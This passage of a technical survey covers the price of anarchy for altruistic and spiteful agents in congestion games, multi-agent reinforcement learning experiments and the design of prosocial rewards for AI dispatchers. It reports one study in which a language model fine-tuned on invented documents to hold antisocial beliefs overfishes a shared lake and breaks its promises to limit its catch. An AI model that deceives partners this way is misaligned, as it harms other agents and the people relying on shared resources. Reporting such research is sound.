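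*SocialJax* (2025) is another suite of multi-agent environments. Its criterion is simpler: the smallest exchange of rewards that reaches at least 95% of the best return. By this measure, every environment in the suite needed some exchange, and a mining game called Coop Mining needed the least.

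## Checking whether a bound is tight and what it says about actual play

A particular group of half-altruistic players may do better than the bound of 2.8, because the bound may not be tight and the group may settle in a better equilibrium than the worst one. The ratio also depends on what the analyst counts as a cost.

### Perceived costs that don't add up to the social cost

As the proof for altruists showed, the ordinary smoothness argument overshoots when perceived costs add up to more than the social cost. Chandan and colleagues show where the excess comes from. Let the perceived costs add up to at least γ times the social cost at every profile, with γ > 1. The smoothness argument then proves

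γ·C(s) ≤ λ·C(o) + μ·C(s),

which gives a ratio of λ/(γ−μ). The usual formula λ/(1−μ) ignores γ and is always higher. Their remedy is to put only the changes in perceived cost on the left side:

Σᵢ [Pᵢ(oᵢ, s₋ᵢ) − Pᵢ(s)] + C(s) ≤ λ·C(o) + μ·C(s).

Under this condition, called generalized smoothness, multiplying all perceived costs by the same factor no longer affects the best bound. The condition also works for rebates, which can push the sum of perceived costs below the social cost, where the ordinary argument fails. Substituting Pᵢ = Cᵢ + αᵢ·C₋ᵢ gives the smoothness condition that Chen and colleagues use for altruists, so their bounds already avoid this problem.

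When players differ, the bound can still be higher than the true price of anarchy. In linear congestion games, rescaling each altruist's cost separately lowered the bound for mixed populations from 7 to 4, but generalized smoothness allows only one scaling factor for all players.

### One game or a whole class

A smoothness bound that is exact for a class of games can be far too high for one game in that class. Chandan and colleagues prove that the best generalized smoothness bound for a single game equals the worst case over all distributions of outcomes in which the players' regrets sum to zero or less. This set is larger than the set of coarse correlated equilibria because one player's negative regret can offset another's positive regret. For example, drivers who obey a traffic light have negative regret, since they do better than if they always stopped or always went.

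Pure equilibria are a small part of this set and can be much better than the rest, as in the games where players choose one resource from a common list. A bound for pure equilibria is therefore safe to use only if the players reach one.

The distinction disappears for congestion games as a class. Roughgarden proved this for selfish players, and Chandan and colleagues extended it to players with distorted costs.

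### Computing the exact value

The proof of this last fact also gives a way to calculate the price of anarchy. Suppose that x players use a resource at equilibrium and y players use it in the optimum, and that z of them use it in both. Let C(x) be the resource's social cost and F(x) the cost that each user perceives. Chandan and colleagues look for the largest number ρ for which some ν ≥ 0 satisfies

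C(y) − ρ·C(x) + ν·[(x−z)·F(x) − (y−z)·F(x+1)] ≥ 0

for every possible combination of x, y and z. When we add this up over all resources, the brackets sum to the perceived cost that players would save by switching to their optimal strategies, minus what they would pay instead. At an equilibrium this sum can't be positive. What remains is C(o) − ρ·C(s) ≥ 0, so the price of anarchy is at most 1/ρ. Chandan and colleagues prove that it is exactly 1/ρ, because they can build a game that reaches it from the inequalities that hold with equality.

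This is a linear program, a problem of maximizing a linear expression under linear constraints. It has two unknowns, and the number of constraints grows only with the square of the number of players.

With two players it can be solved by hand. For delays equal to x and altruism level α, we have C(x) = x² and F(x) = 1 + (1+α)(x−1). Two constraints are decisive when α is between 0 and 1:

- A resource with one user at equilibrium and none in the optimum requires ρ ≤ ν.
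- A resource with one user at equilibrium and the other player in the optimum requires ρ ≤ 1 − (1+α)ν.

The largest possible ρ is 1/(2+α), so the exact price of anarchy for two players is 2+α.

The following game reaches it. Driver 1 can take roads A₁ and B₁, or road B₂ alone. Driver 2 can take A₂ and B₂, or B₁ alone. Each A road takes 1+α hours, and each B road takes as many hours as it has drivers. If both drivers are full altruists (α = 1) and take their longer routes, each spends three hours. A driver who switched would save an hour but add an hour to the other's trip, so neither has a reason to switch. If both took their shorter routes, each would spend one hour.

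With two selfish drivers, the price of anarchy is 2, not 2.5. Reaching 2.5 requires a resource that two players use at equilibrium and a third uses in the optimum. An earlier linear program by Bilò gives 2.5 even for two players because it doesn't track z, the number of players who use a resource both at equilibrium and in the optimum.

Chandan and colleagues solved their program for 20 users across the two-parameter model of Kleer and Schäfer, with both parameters between 0 and 2. Their map reproduces the known formulas where those apply and fills in the values that Kleer and Schäfer had left open. Altruism and spite correspond to the line σ = 1 on this map, with α between −1 and 1. The program gives these exact values there:

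| α | 2 drivers | 20 drivers |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 20 |
| −0.8 | 1.82 | 4.42 |
| −0.5 | 1.75 | 2.21 |
| −0.25 | 1.90 | 2.29 |
| 0 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 |

When α is at least −0.25, 20 drivers are enough to reach the worst case for any number of drivers. Under strong spite, however, the harm comes from crowding, as in the earlier game with 11 drivers on a shared road, and grows with the number of drivers.

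Full altruism raises the price of anarchy more when delays are steeper. The next table shows the price of anarchy for polynomial delays with 100 players (the values for selfish players hold for any large number of players). The last column uses the best toll that depends only on a resource's own delay function and load.

| Degree of delays | Selfish | Full altruists | Selfish, with the best toll |
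|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 3.00 | 2.01 |
| 2 | 9.58 | 13.00 | 5.10 |
| 3 | 41.54 | 57.36 | 15.55 |
| 4 | 267.64 | 391.00 | 55.45 |

Chandan and colleagues obtained the altruists' column by charging selfish players marginal-cost tolls, which give them the same perceived costs as altruists. These tolls make nonatomic traffic optimal, but here they are worse than no toll.

Values like 267.64 occur only with extreme delay functions. Road planners often use a US Bureau of Public Roads formula, in which delay is a constant plus a small term that grows with the fourth power of the load. For this formula, with 50 users and capacities between 1 and 50, the exact price of anarchy for selfish drivers is 36.09. It is therefore worth running the program with the delay functions of the system being studied.

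Calculating a tight bound requires including all types of resource at once. In one example with three players, games with ordinary linear roads have a price of anarchy of 2.5. Games whose roads always take an hour, but seem to players to take x hours when x of them use the road, have a price of anarchy of 2. Games that contain both types have a price of anarchy of 2.6.

A similar program finds the best payoff rule for agents that a designer controls. Chandan and colleagues generated 100,000 welfare functions with diminishing returns and compared the best rule with giving every agent the group's total welfare as its payoff. The best rule lowered the price of anarchy by a factor of about 1.14 on average. All these programs assume that everyone perceives the same cost on a resource, so they don't cover mixed populations.

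### Which equilibrium the group reaches

Even an exact price of anarchy describes only the worst equilibrium, and altruism can move the equilibria of the same game in opposite directions. *Comparative statics of altruism and spite* (Milchtaich, 2012) gives an example in which two firms sell the same good and choose how much to produce. When they are selfish, there are two equilibria. In the first, each firm produces about 1.26 units and earns 0.159. In the second, each produces 3.89 and earns 0.050. If each firm gives the other's profit a weight of 0.05, each firm's output at the first equilibrium falls to 0.73 and its profit rises to 0.268. At the second, output rises to 13.4 and profit falls to 0.015.

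The second equilibrium is unstable. If one firm produces slightly more than the equilibrium amount, the other's best response is to increase its output by even more, and both outputs move further from equilibrium. At the first equilibrium, the best response is smaller than the initial change, so the outputs return to equilibrium.

Milchtaich proves that this pattern is general. He calls a strategy stable if players who switch from it one by one to any nearby strategy lose on average, and definitely unstable if they gain on average. Suppose everyone's altruism rises gradually by the same amount and the equilibrium shifts continuously with it. The group's material payoff then rises if the equilibria along the way are stable and falls if they are definitely unstable.

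This partly answers the pessimistic reading of the bounds. A group is unlikely to stay at an unstable equilibrium, so growing concern for others is unlikely to cause a slow decline. But the bad equilibria behind the bound of (5+4α)/(2+α) appear suddenly, and the theorem doesn't cover that case. In Milchtaich's version of the circular game, the outcome in which everybody takes the long route becomes an equilibrium only when altruism reaches a threshold, which is 0.4 with delays of 1.4x on the h resources. Above the threshold the outcome is stable, although its social cost is 2.75 times the optimum.

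A group already at the good equilibrium of this game stays there as its altruism grows. Groups that have not settled, or that a disturbance has pushed out of the good equilibrium, are the ones at risk.

The threshold exists because each player must move entirely or not at all. Milchtaich also analyses a three-player network in which players can split their shipments between routes. Selfish players send a tenth of their goods by the long routes, and the total cost is 9.69, compared with a minimum of 9. The share on the long routes falls as altruism grows, reaching zero at an altruism level of 1/3. He proves that every linear congestion game with divisible shipments has a single equilibrium for each common altruism level from −1 up to 1. This equilibrium is stable, and its cost never rises with altruism.

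Some games have no stable equilibrium. In a variant of rock-paper-scissors that Milchtaich describes, the only equilibrium is unstable, and each player's payoff there falls from −0.411 to −0.437 as altruism rises from 0 to 0.4. Players who keep learning may never settle on an equilibrium in such a game, so the relevant bounds are those for coarse correlated equilibria. Some kinds of stability also don't prevent altruism from making everyone worse off. Milchtaich shows that this can happen at equilibria that are stable under the replicator dynamics, a standard model in which strategies spread when they earn more than average.

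The theorem also requires all players to be equally altruistic. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population with 60% altruists was stable and did worse than an all-selfish one.

### What the ratio leaves to the analyst

In Pigou's example, the average trip takes an hour in equilibrium and 45 minutes in the optimum, a ratio of 1.33. Suppose that all drivers first have to cross a bridge, which always takes an hour. Their choices don't change, and they still lose 15 minutes on average, but the ratio falls to 2/1.75 ≈ 1.14. If the bridge took ten hours to cross, the ratio would be 1.02.

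This doesn't affect worst-case bounds for a class, because the class includes networks without a bridge. But it makes measured ratios hard to compare, since they depend on how much of each journey the analyst includes. In *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (2025), Shilov, He and colleagues propose measuring savings instead of costs. A traveller's saving is their reservation cost, the highest cost at which they would still travel, minus their actual cost. The invariant price of anarchy is the welfare from savings in the optimum divided by that in the worst equilibrium.

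If drivers in Pigou's example would accept a trip of up to two hours, they save an hour in equilibrium and an average of 1.25 hours in the optimum, so the ratio is 1.25. Adding the bridge raises both the trip time and the reservation cost by an hour, so the ratio stays the same. But the ratio depends on the reservation cost, which is hard to observe. Without the bridge, a reservation cost of five hours would give a ratio of 4.25/4 ≈ 1.06.

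The method also requires choosing how to combine different people's savings. Adding them up is reasonable if they are all in the same unit. If the units may differ between people, Shilov and colleagues multiply the savings, because rescaling one person's savings then changes both products being compared by the same factor. A planner can also look only at the person who saves least.

The way travellers' savings are combined can reverse a policy conclusion. In one example with two travellers, a toll raises the ratio from 1.055 to 1.086 if savings are added and lowers it from 1.134 to 1.057 if they are multiplied. If the outcome is judged by the worse-off traveller, the ratio is 1.143 with or without the toll.

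A simulation of 14,178 trips on a simplified road network of Zurich included business travellers, commuters and leisure travellers, who value time differently. Measured by total savings, raising the toll from 0.0002 to 0.0006 francs per kilometre made traffic substantially more efficient. For the worst-off group, none of the tolls tested did better than no toll. The printed tolls amount to a few centimes per hundred kilometres, which drivers would hardly notice, so the difference between the two criteria is more informative than the toll amounts.

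*Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (Shilov, Nax and Bolognani, 2026) extends the idea to proofs. In its two-player example, tripling one player's payoffs moves the usual ratio of total payoffs from 3/2 to 13/8, while the ratio of products stays at 9/4. The same numbers arise in a prisoner's dilemma where each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 4 while the cooperator gets 1. Tripling the first player's payoffs makes 13 the highest total, reached when that player defects alone, compared with 12 when both cooperate.

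Multiplicative smoothness replaces the sums in the smoothness inequality with products. Its bounds hold for pure equilibria and, in a special case, for coarse correlated ones. Shilov and colleagues obtain a bound of 2ᵖ for games in which each player picks one resource and payoffs follow a power law of degree p.

The argument for products is weaker when players are altruistic. Rescaling one person's payoffs doesn't change selfish behaviour, but an altruist adds other people's payoffs to their own, which assumes a common unit. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a defector gains 1 and reduces the other player's payoff by 2, so α = 1/2 is enough to sustain cooperation. If the first player's payoffs are tripled, that player needs α = 1.5 and the other needs only 1/6. An analyst who reports an altruism level has therefore already compared people's payoffs, and can add them up with no further assumption.

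### Measuring real traffic

In *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, Zhang, Pourazarm and colleagues (2016) estimated the inefficiency of a real road network. They used traffic data from eastern Massachusetts to infer how many people travel between each pair of places and how they choose routes, then compared the total travel time under selfish and socially optimal routing in the resulting model. The estimate depends on the model because nobody observes the optimal traffic.

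*How bad is selfish routing in practice?* (2017) compared recorded trips of students in Singapore with an online route planner's times for the same journeys. Dividing the recorded time by the planner's time in heavy traffic gives a lower estimate of the price of anarchy, and dividing by its time in light traffic gives an upper one. For students travelling by car, the estimates were 1.40 and 1.94. Both are above the worst case of 1.33 for selfish traffic with linear delays and below the 2.15 for polynomial delays of degree 4. But recorded trips may also be slow for reasons unrelated to selfish routing, such as a wrong turn or a stop.

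Monnot, Benita and Piliouras (2017), in *Routing Games in the Wild*, used detailed data on thousands of Singapore commuters to ask whether traffic reaches an equilibrium and whether people behave as if they were minimizing travel time. The second question matters more for the guarantees, because they require only low regret, not an equilibrium. Regret here is the average time a commuter could save by always using their best single route. With linear delays and many small drivers, the average trip takes at most 4/3 of the optimal average plus 4/3 of the average regret. If the optimal average is 30 minutes and the average regret is three minutes, the bound is 44 minutes, compared with 40 when there is no regret.

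None of these three designs isolates concern for others. Suppose 80% of the drivers in Pigou's example take the narrow road. Selfish drivers who judged the traffic correctly and didn't mind risk would all take it. The drivers may be altruists with α = 1/4, selfish drivers who overestimate the traffic by a quarter, or risk-averse drivers for whom the narrow road's unreliability adds a quarter to its delay. All three groups choose as if the narrow road took 1.25x hours, so we can't tell them apart from traffic counts on these roads.

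An experiment could separate regard for others from risk aversion and misjudged traffic by changing what drivers know. Telling them the exact traffic on each road removes the misjudgement, and making delays certain removes the risk. If the experimenter then varies how much a driver's choice delays other people, while keeping that driver's own travel times fixed, any change in route reflects regard for others. At the point where the driver switches routes, α equals the extra time the driver accepts divided by the time the others save.

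## Testing prosocial rewards with learning agents

Researchers can't tell from traffic counts how much drivers care about each other, but they know exactly how much weight artificial agents give to others because they write the agents' rewards. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and repeats those that bring more reward. Researchers can make a selfish learner altruistic by adding part of the other agents' rewards to its own, then compare the selfish and altruistic versions.

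### Stag hunts

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, started with two players who each hunt or forage. A forager always gets 1. A hunter gets 2 if the other player hunts too, and much less otherwise. The learners maximized

(1−ξ)·own reward + ξ·partner's reward,

which is the scale of Caragiannis and colleagues. The experiments used ξ = 0 and ξ = 1/2, which correspond to selfishness and full altruism (α = 1).

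Suppose a lone hunter loses 2. A selfish player then hunts only if it thinks the other will hunt with probability at least 3/4. A full altruist also counts the partner's loss from hunting alone, so a probability of 3/8 is enough, and more starting beliefs lead to joint hunting. Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that raising either player's altruism always enlarges this set of starting beliefs. In their simulations, one altruist helped almost as much as two.

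Joint foraging is still an equilibrium for two full altruists, because a player who hunts alone lowers the total payoff from 2 to −1. Joint hunting gives a total of 4, so the price of anarchy is 2 whether the players are selfish or altruistic. Altruism only makes joint foraging less likely, and the price of anarchy doesn't depend on how likely an equilibrium is.

### What a training run can show about a bound

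A training run ends in one outcome, which depends on the starting point, the learning algorithm and chance. A bound on the price of anarchy covers every equilibrium, including those that no run reaches, so good runs can't lower the bound, however many there are. A bad run can limit how good a guarantee can be, but only if its outcome is an equilibrium. That is hard to check in a complex environment, because it requires finding every agent's best alternative.

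The bounds for no-regret learners don't automatically apply either, because the agents in these experiments are neural networks whose training algorithms don't guarantee low regret. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof that their agents converge to any equilibrium.

Researchers also rarely know the best possible outcome in these environments, so they compare altruistic agents with selfish ones. This comparison resembles Brown's perversity index, but uses the outcomes that training happened to reach instead of the worst ones.

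### Whether the group earns more

Most of the evidence comes from versions of Clean Up and Commons Harvest, the two apple-picking games in which Willis and colleagues estimated self-interest levels. In many versions, agents can fine each other with a beam, which lowers the user's reward by 1 and the target's by 50.

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, gave groups of five agents a dislike of unequal rewards instead of altruism. Each agent maximized

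own reward − a·(average amount by which others are ahead) − b·(average amount by which the agent is ahead).

The comparison uses a running total of recent rewards because agents earn at different times. In Clean Up, groups that disliked being ahead earned far more than selfish groups, and two of their agents regularly cleaned the river. The effect disappeared when the researchers delayed the penalty, which suggests that it works by immediately penalizing agents for choices whose harm appears only later.

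In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020), each agent has a preferred split of rewards, expressed as an angle. At 0° it wants everything for itself, at 45° equal shares, and at 90° everything for the others. Its reward is its own earnings minus a penalty proportional to the gap between the actual and preferred angles. This reward doesn't correspond to any altruism level α, because the penalty depends only on how the earnings are divided, not on their size.

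McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents that played in random groups of five. In some populations all agents had the same angle, and in others the angles varied around an average. The table shows average group returns, with equality scores in brackets. A score of 1 means equal rewards, and 0 means that one agent gets everything.

| Population | Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| All at 0° | 588 (0.90) | −10 (0.16) |
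| All at 45° | 666 (0.97) | 1 (0.54) |
| All at 90° | 1,553 (0.29) | 564 (0.41) |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 (0.95) | 6 (0.38) |
| Mixed, average 60° | 861 (0.91) | 319 (0.64) |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 (0.76) | 1,939 (0.87) |

When all agents were at 90°, most worked for the others and a few collected nearly all the apples. In Clean Up, the mixed population with an average of 75° earned more than three times as much and shared it more equally. McKee and colleagues credit the diversity of preferences, but they didn't train a population with everyone at 75°, so the gain could come from the lower average angle instead.

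*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura et al., 2022) combined altruism and fairness by having agents value the others' expected future rewards and an even distribution of those rewards. These agents earned more in Clean Up and Harvest than selfish or inequity-averse agents. Altruism encouraged agents to clean, while the fairness preference led them to reciprocate.

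Xu and colleagues start from the altruism formula of Chen and colleagues, but apply it to the logarithms of rewards. Agent i maximizes

log Vᵢ + α·(sum of log Vⱼ over the other agents),

where V is an agent's expected total reward. With logarithms, the altruism level needed for cooperation no longer depends on the units of the payoffs. In the previous section's prisoner's dilemma, both players need ln(4/3)/ln 3 ≈ 0.26, even after one player's payoffs triple.

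In Clean Up with seven agents, full altruists collected about 120 apples per episode when they maximized the sum of logarithms, but only about 40 when they maximized the plain sum. With the plain sum, two agents harvested while the others cleaned or did nothing.

The plain-sum agents all tried to maximize total reward, yet they earned a third of what the other group did, so conflicting interests can't explain the difference. They may have been stuck at a local optimum that no agent could improve on alone, as in the circular congestion game. Or they may not have learned which of their actions mattered, because most of each agent's reward came from what the others did. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

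Xu and colleagues also varied α with the logarithmic objective. The group of agents collected the most apples at α = 0.7, fewer at 0.2 and the fewest at 1. This result comes from only one environment, with short, 100-step episodes.

In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) got a very different result with a plain altruistic term, which added a multiple of the other agents' average recent reward to each agent's own. Five such agents collected 1,530 apples per episode in Clean Up, more than any other group, while selfish agents rarely cleaned. But the poorest agent earned nothing, and the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. In Commons Harvest with seven agents, altruism also raised the total, but almost all of the extra apples went to one agent.

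Altruistic learners need to know how others are doing, but real agents usually can't see each other's rewards. Mohamed and colleagues therefore had each agent learn to predict its own reward, then use that predictor to estimate others' rewards from what it saw them do. In Clean Up, agents that combined these estimates with a dislike of inequality collected about 12% fewer apples than the best altruists, but each did about a fifth of the cleaning and got about a fifth of the apples.

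### Bad outcomes that remain and new ones that appear

The average payoff can rise even though a bad equilibrium remains. In Escape Room, one of the games Mohamed and colleagues use, five agents each choose to stay where they are, pull a lever, or go to the door. Pulling the lever lowers an agent's payoff by 1. If at least three pull it at the same time, the door opens and everyone at the door gets 10. The best outcome has three agents at the lever and two at the door, for a total payoff of 2·10 − 3 = 17. Selfish agents got a total of 0, while altruistic agents reached 17.

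If everybody stays put, however, an agent who pulls the lever alone loses 1 and the door remains closed, so staying put is an equilibrium even for full altruists. The worst equilibrium therefore gives a total reward of 0 out of a possible 17, the same as for selfish agents. Altruism does stabilize the best outcome. In a single round, α = 1/20 is enough, because an agent who stops pulling the lever saves 1 while the two at the door lose 20 in total.

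Peysakhovich and Lerer's agents did reach the bad equilibria in a similar game. Five players each chose an effort from 0 to 5 and received a multiple of the lowest effort in the group, minus their own effort. Even when all five were altruistic and the multiple was high, they coordinated poorly. A player who raises their effort alone lowers their own reward and helps nobody, unless that player was the only one at the lowest level.

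Some reward terms lead to bad outcomes that selfish agents avoid. In Commons Harvest, Mohamed and colleagues gave seven agents a dislike of inequality and access to each other's true rewards. The agents either fined each other or almost stopped harvesting, and their total return was −1,935, while selfish agents had a positive total. An agent who dislikes being behind has a reason to fine whoever is ahead. Hughes and colleagues had already seen large losses to fines in Harvest, although their five agents still did better overall than selfish ones.

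A strong dislike of being ahead can also stop production. In Clean Up, agents with this preference and access to true rewards harvested nothing in any of the runs that Mohamed and colleagues used to choose the strength of the penalty. Rewards are equal when nobody harvests, so the first agent to eat an apple is penalized for being ahead.

These failures come from a dislike of inequality, which the altruism model behind the bounds doesn't include. None of the experiments used a game like the circular one, in which altruism alone creates a bad equilibrium. Testing such a game would take only three agents with two choices each, and would show how often learners reach that equilibrium.

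### When only some agents are prosocial

A single altruist can be enough to get a group to cooperate if the others learn from its behaviour. Peysakhovich and Lerer had five agents play stag hunts on a network, each choosing one action for all its neighbours. When one agent was linked to all the others and they had no other links, making that agent altruistic greatly increased the chance that everyone hunted. When all five were linked to each other, one altruist made little difference.

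The effect of one altruist also depends on how easily the others can discover the good outcome. One altruist helped in a two-player harvesting game, where plants are worth more if both players let them ripen, but helped little in a grid version of the stag hunt, where the stag chases the nearest agent. The stag usually gored agents moving at random before they learned to hunt together.

Hughes and colleagues found that one agent who disliked earning less than others could make a group of five harvest sustainably by fining those who took too much. In the Clean Up game, a dislike of earning more than others worked only if most of the group had it, because selfish agents could exploit those who did.

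In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) tested mixed groups of language models on a shared fishery. Five agents fish a lake that holds 100 tons. The remaining fish double after each month's catch, up to 100 tons, so the group can take 50 tons a month indefinitely. Over twelve months the maximum catch is 11·50 + 100 = 650 tons, compared with 100 if they empty the lake in the first month. All agents had instructions to maximize their own long-term income.

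The researchers trained copies of the model Qwen3-32B on invented documents that described AI users as mostly helping others or mostly exploiting them. The table calls these copies prosocial and antisocial. The reward stayed the same.

| Group of five | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months survived |
|---|---|---|
| All unmodified | 5 of 5 | 12.0 |
| One prosocial, four unmodified | 14 of 15 | 11.7 |
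| All prosocial | 6 of 15 | 9.3 |
| One antisocial, four unmodified | 0 of 15 | 3.7 |
| All antisocial | 0 of 15 | 1.1 |

One antisocial agent was enough to ruin every group. It took 23.3 tons on average in the first month, while the others took 10 each, which left 73 tons for the second month. Even if all five took only 10 tons each from then on, the lake would run out in the third month. After promising to limit its catch, the antisocial agent broke the promise in 82% of the following months.

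If all five agents try to take 30 tons each, one agent can't prevent a collapse by holding back, because the other four still try to take 120 tons in total. An empty lake is therefore an equilibrium at any altruism level.

Groups of prosocial agents did worse than unmodified ones, but this isn't evidence that altruism does harm, because the training changed what the models believed about people and not the weight they gave to others' income. Some trained models also failed to answer in the required format, and more training only partly fixed this. The results also depend on the model, since unmodified groups of another model, OLMo, exhausted the lake in about half the runs.

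Instructions are another way to make language models consider others. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) used the same fishery and told agents to consider what would happen if everyone took as much as they did. This didn't help the Llama-2 models or Qwen-2.5-7B, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 kept the lake stocked for twelve months with or without the instruction. All of these models are old now.

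Language models are also poor substitutes for groups of people with mixed motives. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compared twelve models with human experiments. In prisoner's dilemmas, people cooperate 20% to 50% of the time, but every model either cooperated much more often or never did. In public goods games, people's contributions usually decline over time, which only one model reproduced. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that models that reason at length before answering become free-riders in such games. A language model's regard for others is therefore hard to predict unless a reward or instruction sets it.

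Mixed traffic comes closest to the routing theory because researchers can use marginal harm as the reward term. *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (2026) trained automated vehicles to choose routes in simulated cities, with a reward that combined their own travel time with the delay they caused others. In Ingolstadt, with 40% of the vehicles automated, selfish routing lengthened the other vehicles' trips by 1.7%, and the social term reduced this to 1.1%. The term also helped in the other cities and at the other shares of automated vehicles tested. Giving it more weight, however, did not bring the system to the desired performance.

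*RouteRL* (2025), a software package for such experiments, includes eleven road networks and lets researchers make automated vehicles selfish, altruistic or malicious. It simulates human drivers with standard models of route choice. Researchers could use it to look for the harm that Brown's theory predicts when some drivers can't use every road.

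## Deciding whether to build prosocial rewards into AI agents

A company that deploys learning agents can set their altruism level as freely as researchers can in an experiment. No single value suits every system, but four questions narrow the choice:

1. What kind of game do the agents play? Altruism improves the worst case if each agent is negligible, or if each picks one resource from a common list and they reach a pure equilibrium. It can make the worst case worse if a few agents each control a lot of traffic, or if agents share the price of facilities. In valid utility games the guarantee stays the same.
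2. Will all the agents have the same weight? If they also meet selfish agents or people, the guarantees for uniform populations don't apply.
3. Can the designer influence which equilibrium the agents reach? If so, the best equilibrium matters most, and altruism usually improves it. Otherwise the designer has to plan for the worst one.
4. Is the aim a better worst case, or an optimum that the agents can reach and keep? The two aims can call for different values of α.

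Trained agents may not meet the conditions of the theorems behind these answers, so choosing a reward based on the theorems relies on inference, even where the calculations are exact.

### A fleet with two dispatchers or two thousand drivers

Suppose two thousand delivery vans cross a river every morning. The tunnel takes x hours when x thousand vans use it, and the bridge always takes 2 hours and 6 minutes. Beyond the river, a north road and a south road each take x hours when x thousand vans use them. Half of the vans can take the north road directly to their customers, or make a 75-minute detour and use the south road. For the other half, the south road is direct and the north road requires the detour.

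In the best plan, about half the vans use the tunnel and the rest use the bridge, and everybody takes the direct road. The average trip then takes 2 hours and 33 minutes.

Suppose first that two AI dispatchers run the fleet. Each sends its thousand vans along a single route, chosen to minimize their travel time plus α times that of the other thousand. If the dispatchers are selfish (α = 0), the tunnel and the direct road are quicker whatever the other dispatcher does, so both choose them, and the average trip takes three hours.

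At α = 0.5, one dispatcher moves to the bridge, because this delays its own vans by 6 minutes each and saves the others an hour each. But a new equilibrium also appears beyond the river, in which both dispatchers take the detour and then use each other's road. This part of the trip takes 2 hours and 15 minutes. A dispatcher that returned to its direct road would share it with the other and take two hours. This would save its own vans 15 minutes but delay the others by an hour, which it counts as 30 minutes. Both therefore stay on the detours, and the average trip takes 3 hours and 48 minutes.

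Now suppose each van has its own agent. A van that switches from the detour to the direct road adds as much delay to the direct road as it removes from the detour, so every van takes the direct road at every altruism level. At the river, agents with α = 0.5 perceive the tunnel as taking 1.5x hours, and 1,400 vans use it. At α = 1, 1,050 vans use it, which is optimal.

| | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
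|---|---|---|---|
| Average trip, two dispatchers, worst pure equilibrium | 3 h 00 | 3 h 48 | 3 h 48 |
| Average trip, two dispatchers, best equilibrium | 3 h 00 | 2 h 33 | 2 h 33 |
| Average trip, 2,000 separate vans | 3 h 00 | 2 h 37 | 2 h 33 |
| Worst ratio to the optimum on any network with linear delays, large players | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3 |
| The same ratio for negligible drivers | 1.33 | 1.07 | 1 |

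A designer who can't influence the equilibrium should leave the two dispatchers selfish but make the separate vans fully altruistic. The roads, the traffic and the best average trip are the same in both versions.

The detours are stable because each dispatcher moves so many vans at once. Suppose four dispatchers control 500 vans each and all use the detours. A dispatcher that returns to its direct road saves 45 minutes for each van it moves and causes the other dispatchers' vans a net total delay of 30 minutes per van moved. Even a full altruist would return, so in this network dividing control among more agents makes the detours unstable.

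On other networks, having more agents may not be enough. Paccagnan, Chandan and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games*, explain why for marginal-cost tolls, which have the same effect as full altruism. Earlier work found that these tolls become optimal as the number of agents grows on a fixed network. But the worst-case ratio of 3 still applies to large numbers of agents, because the worst network can change as their number grows.

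A designer who knows the network can also tune the altruism level to it. At any α between 0.1 and 0.25, one of the two dispatchers moves to the bridge, but neither stays on a detour, so every pure equilibrium is optimal. For a few large agents, using just enough altruism to make the optimum stable therefore seems wiser than using as much as possible. The designer still has to check for bad equilibria at that level, because some games have them even when players are selfish.

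### When half the traffic belongs to somebody else

Suppose that only a thousand of the vehicles belong to the fleet, each with its own agent, and the other thousand drivers choose their fastest route. The result then depends on whose travel time the fleet's agents take into account.

| What each fleet agent minimizes | Average trip, fleet | Average trip, other drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Its own time | 3 h 00 | 3 h 00 |
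| Total time of the fleet | 2 h 48 | 2 h 33 |
| Total time of everybody | 3 h 03 | 2 h 03 |

If the agents count everybody's time, 950 of the fleet's vans take the bridge and the tunnel becomes fast for everyone else. Total travel time is as low as it can be, but the other drivers get all the benefit, and the fleet is three minutes slower than if each van had minimized its own time. If the agents count only the fleet's time, 450 vans take the bridge, and both the fleet and the other drivers gain. An operator that pays for its own delays would probably choose this second objective.

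Willis and colleagues make a similar objection to prosocial rewards in general. Such rewards can lead learning algorithms to cooperate, but independent, self-interested agents may have no good reason to adopt them. Norms and institutions help humans cooperate, but Willis and colleagues say it is unclear whether artificial agents will have anything similar. They therefore look for agreements that benefit every agent that signs them.

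In this example altruism never lengthens the average trip, because every vehicle is allowed to use both river crossings. Brown proved that altruists can raise total travel time if some routes are closed to some drivers. Before adding a prosocial term, the designer of a mixed system should therefore check who can use the roads that altruists would leave.

### Objections and replies

The main argument for a prosocial term is that it can keep a good outcome in place. An altruistic dispatcher would stay on the bridge when a selfish one would move to the tunnel to save its vans six minutes. But the same concern for others also keeps the detours in place, so the designer has to consider how the system starts and what might disturb it.

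Altruistic dispatchers that start on the direct roads stay there. But if roadworks block both direct roads for a week, both dispatchers switch to the detours. When the roads reopen, selfish dispatchers go back, but dispatchers with α = 0.5 stay on the detours. A designer who relies on a good starting point therefore also needs a way to reset the agents.

Another argument for prosocial rewards is that every increase in α improves the guarantee for large populations whose agents all share the same α. But a company can set α only for its own agents. On large networks, a few selfish drivers from elsewhere can remove the guarantee, though on parallel roads open to everyone they weaken it only gradually. The case for altruism is therefore strongest where one operator runs all the traffic, as in a warehouse, or where the network is simple.

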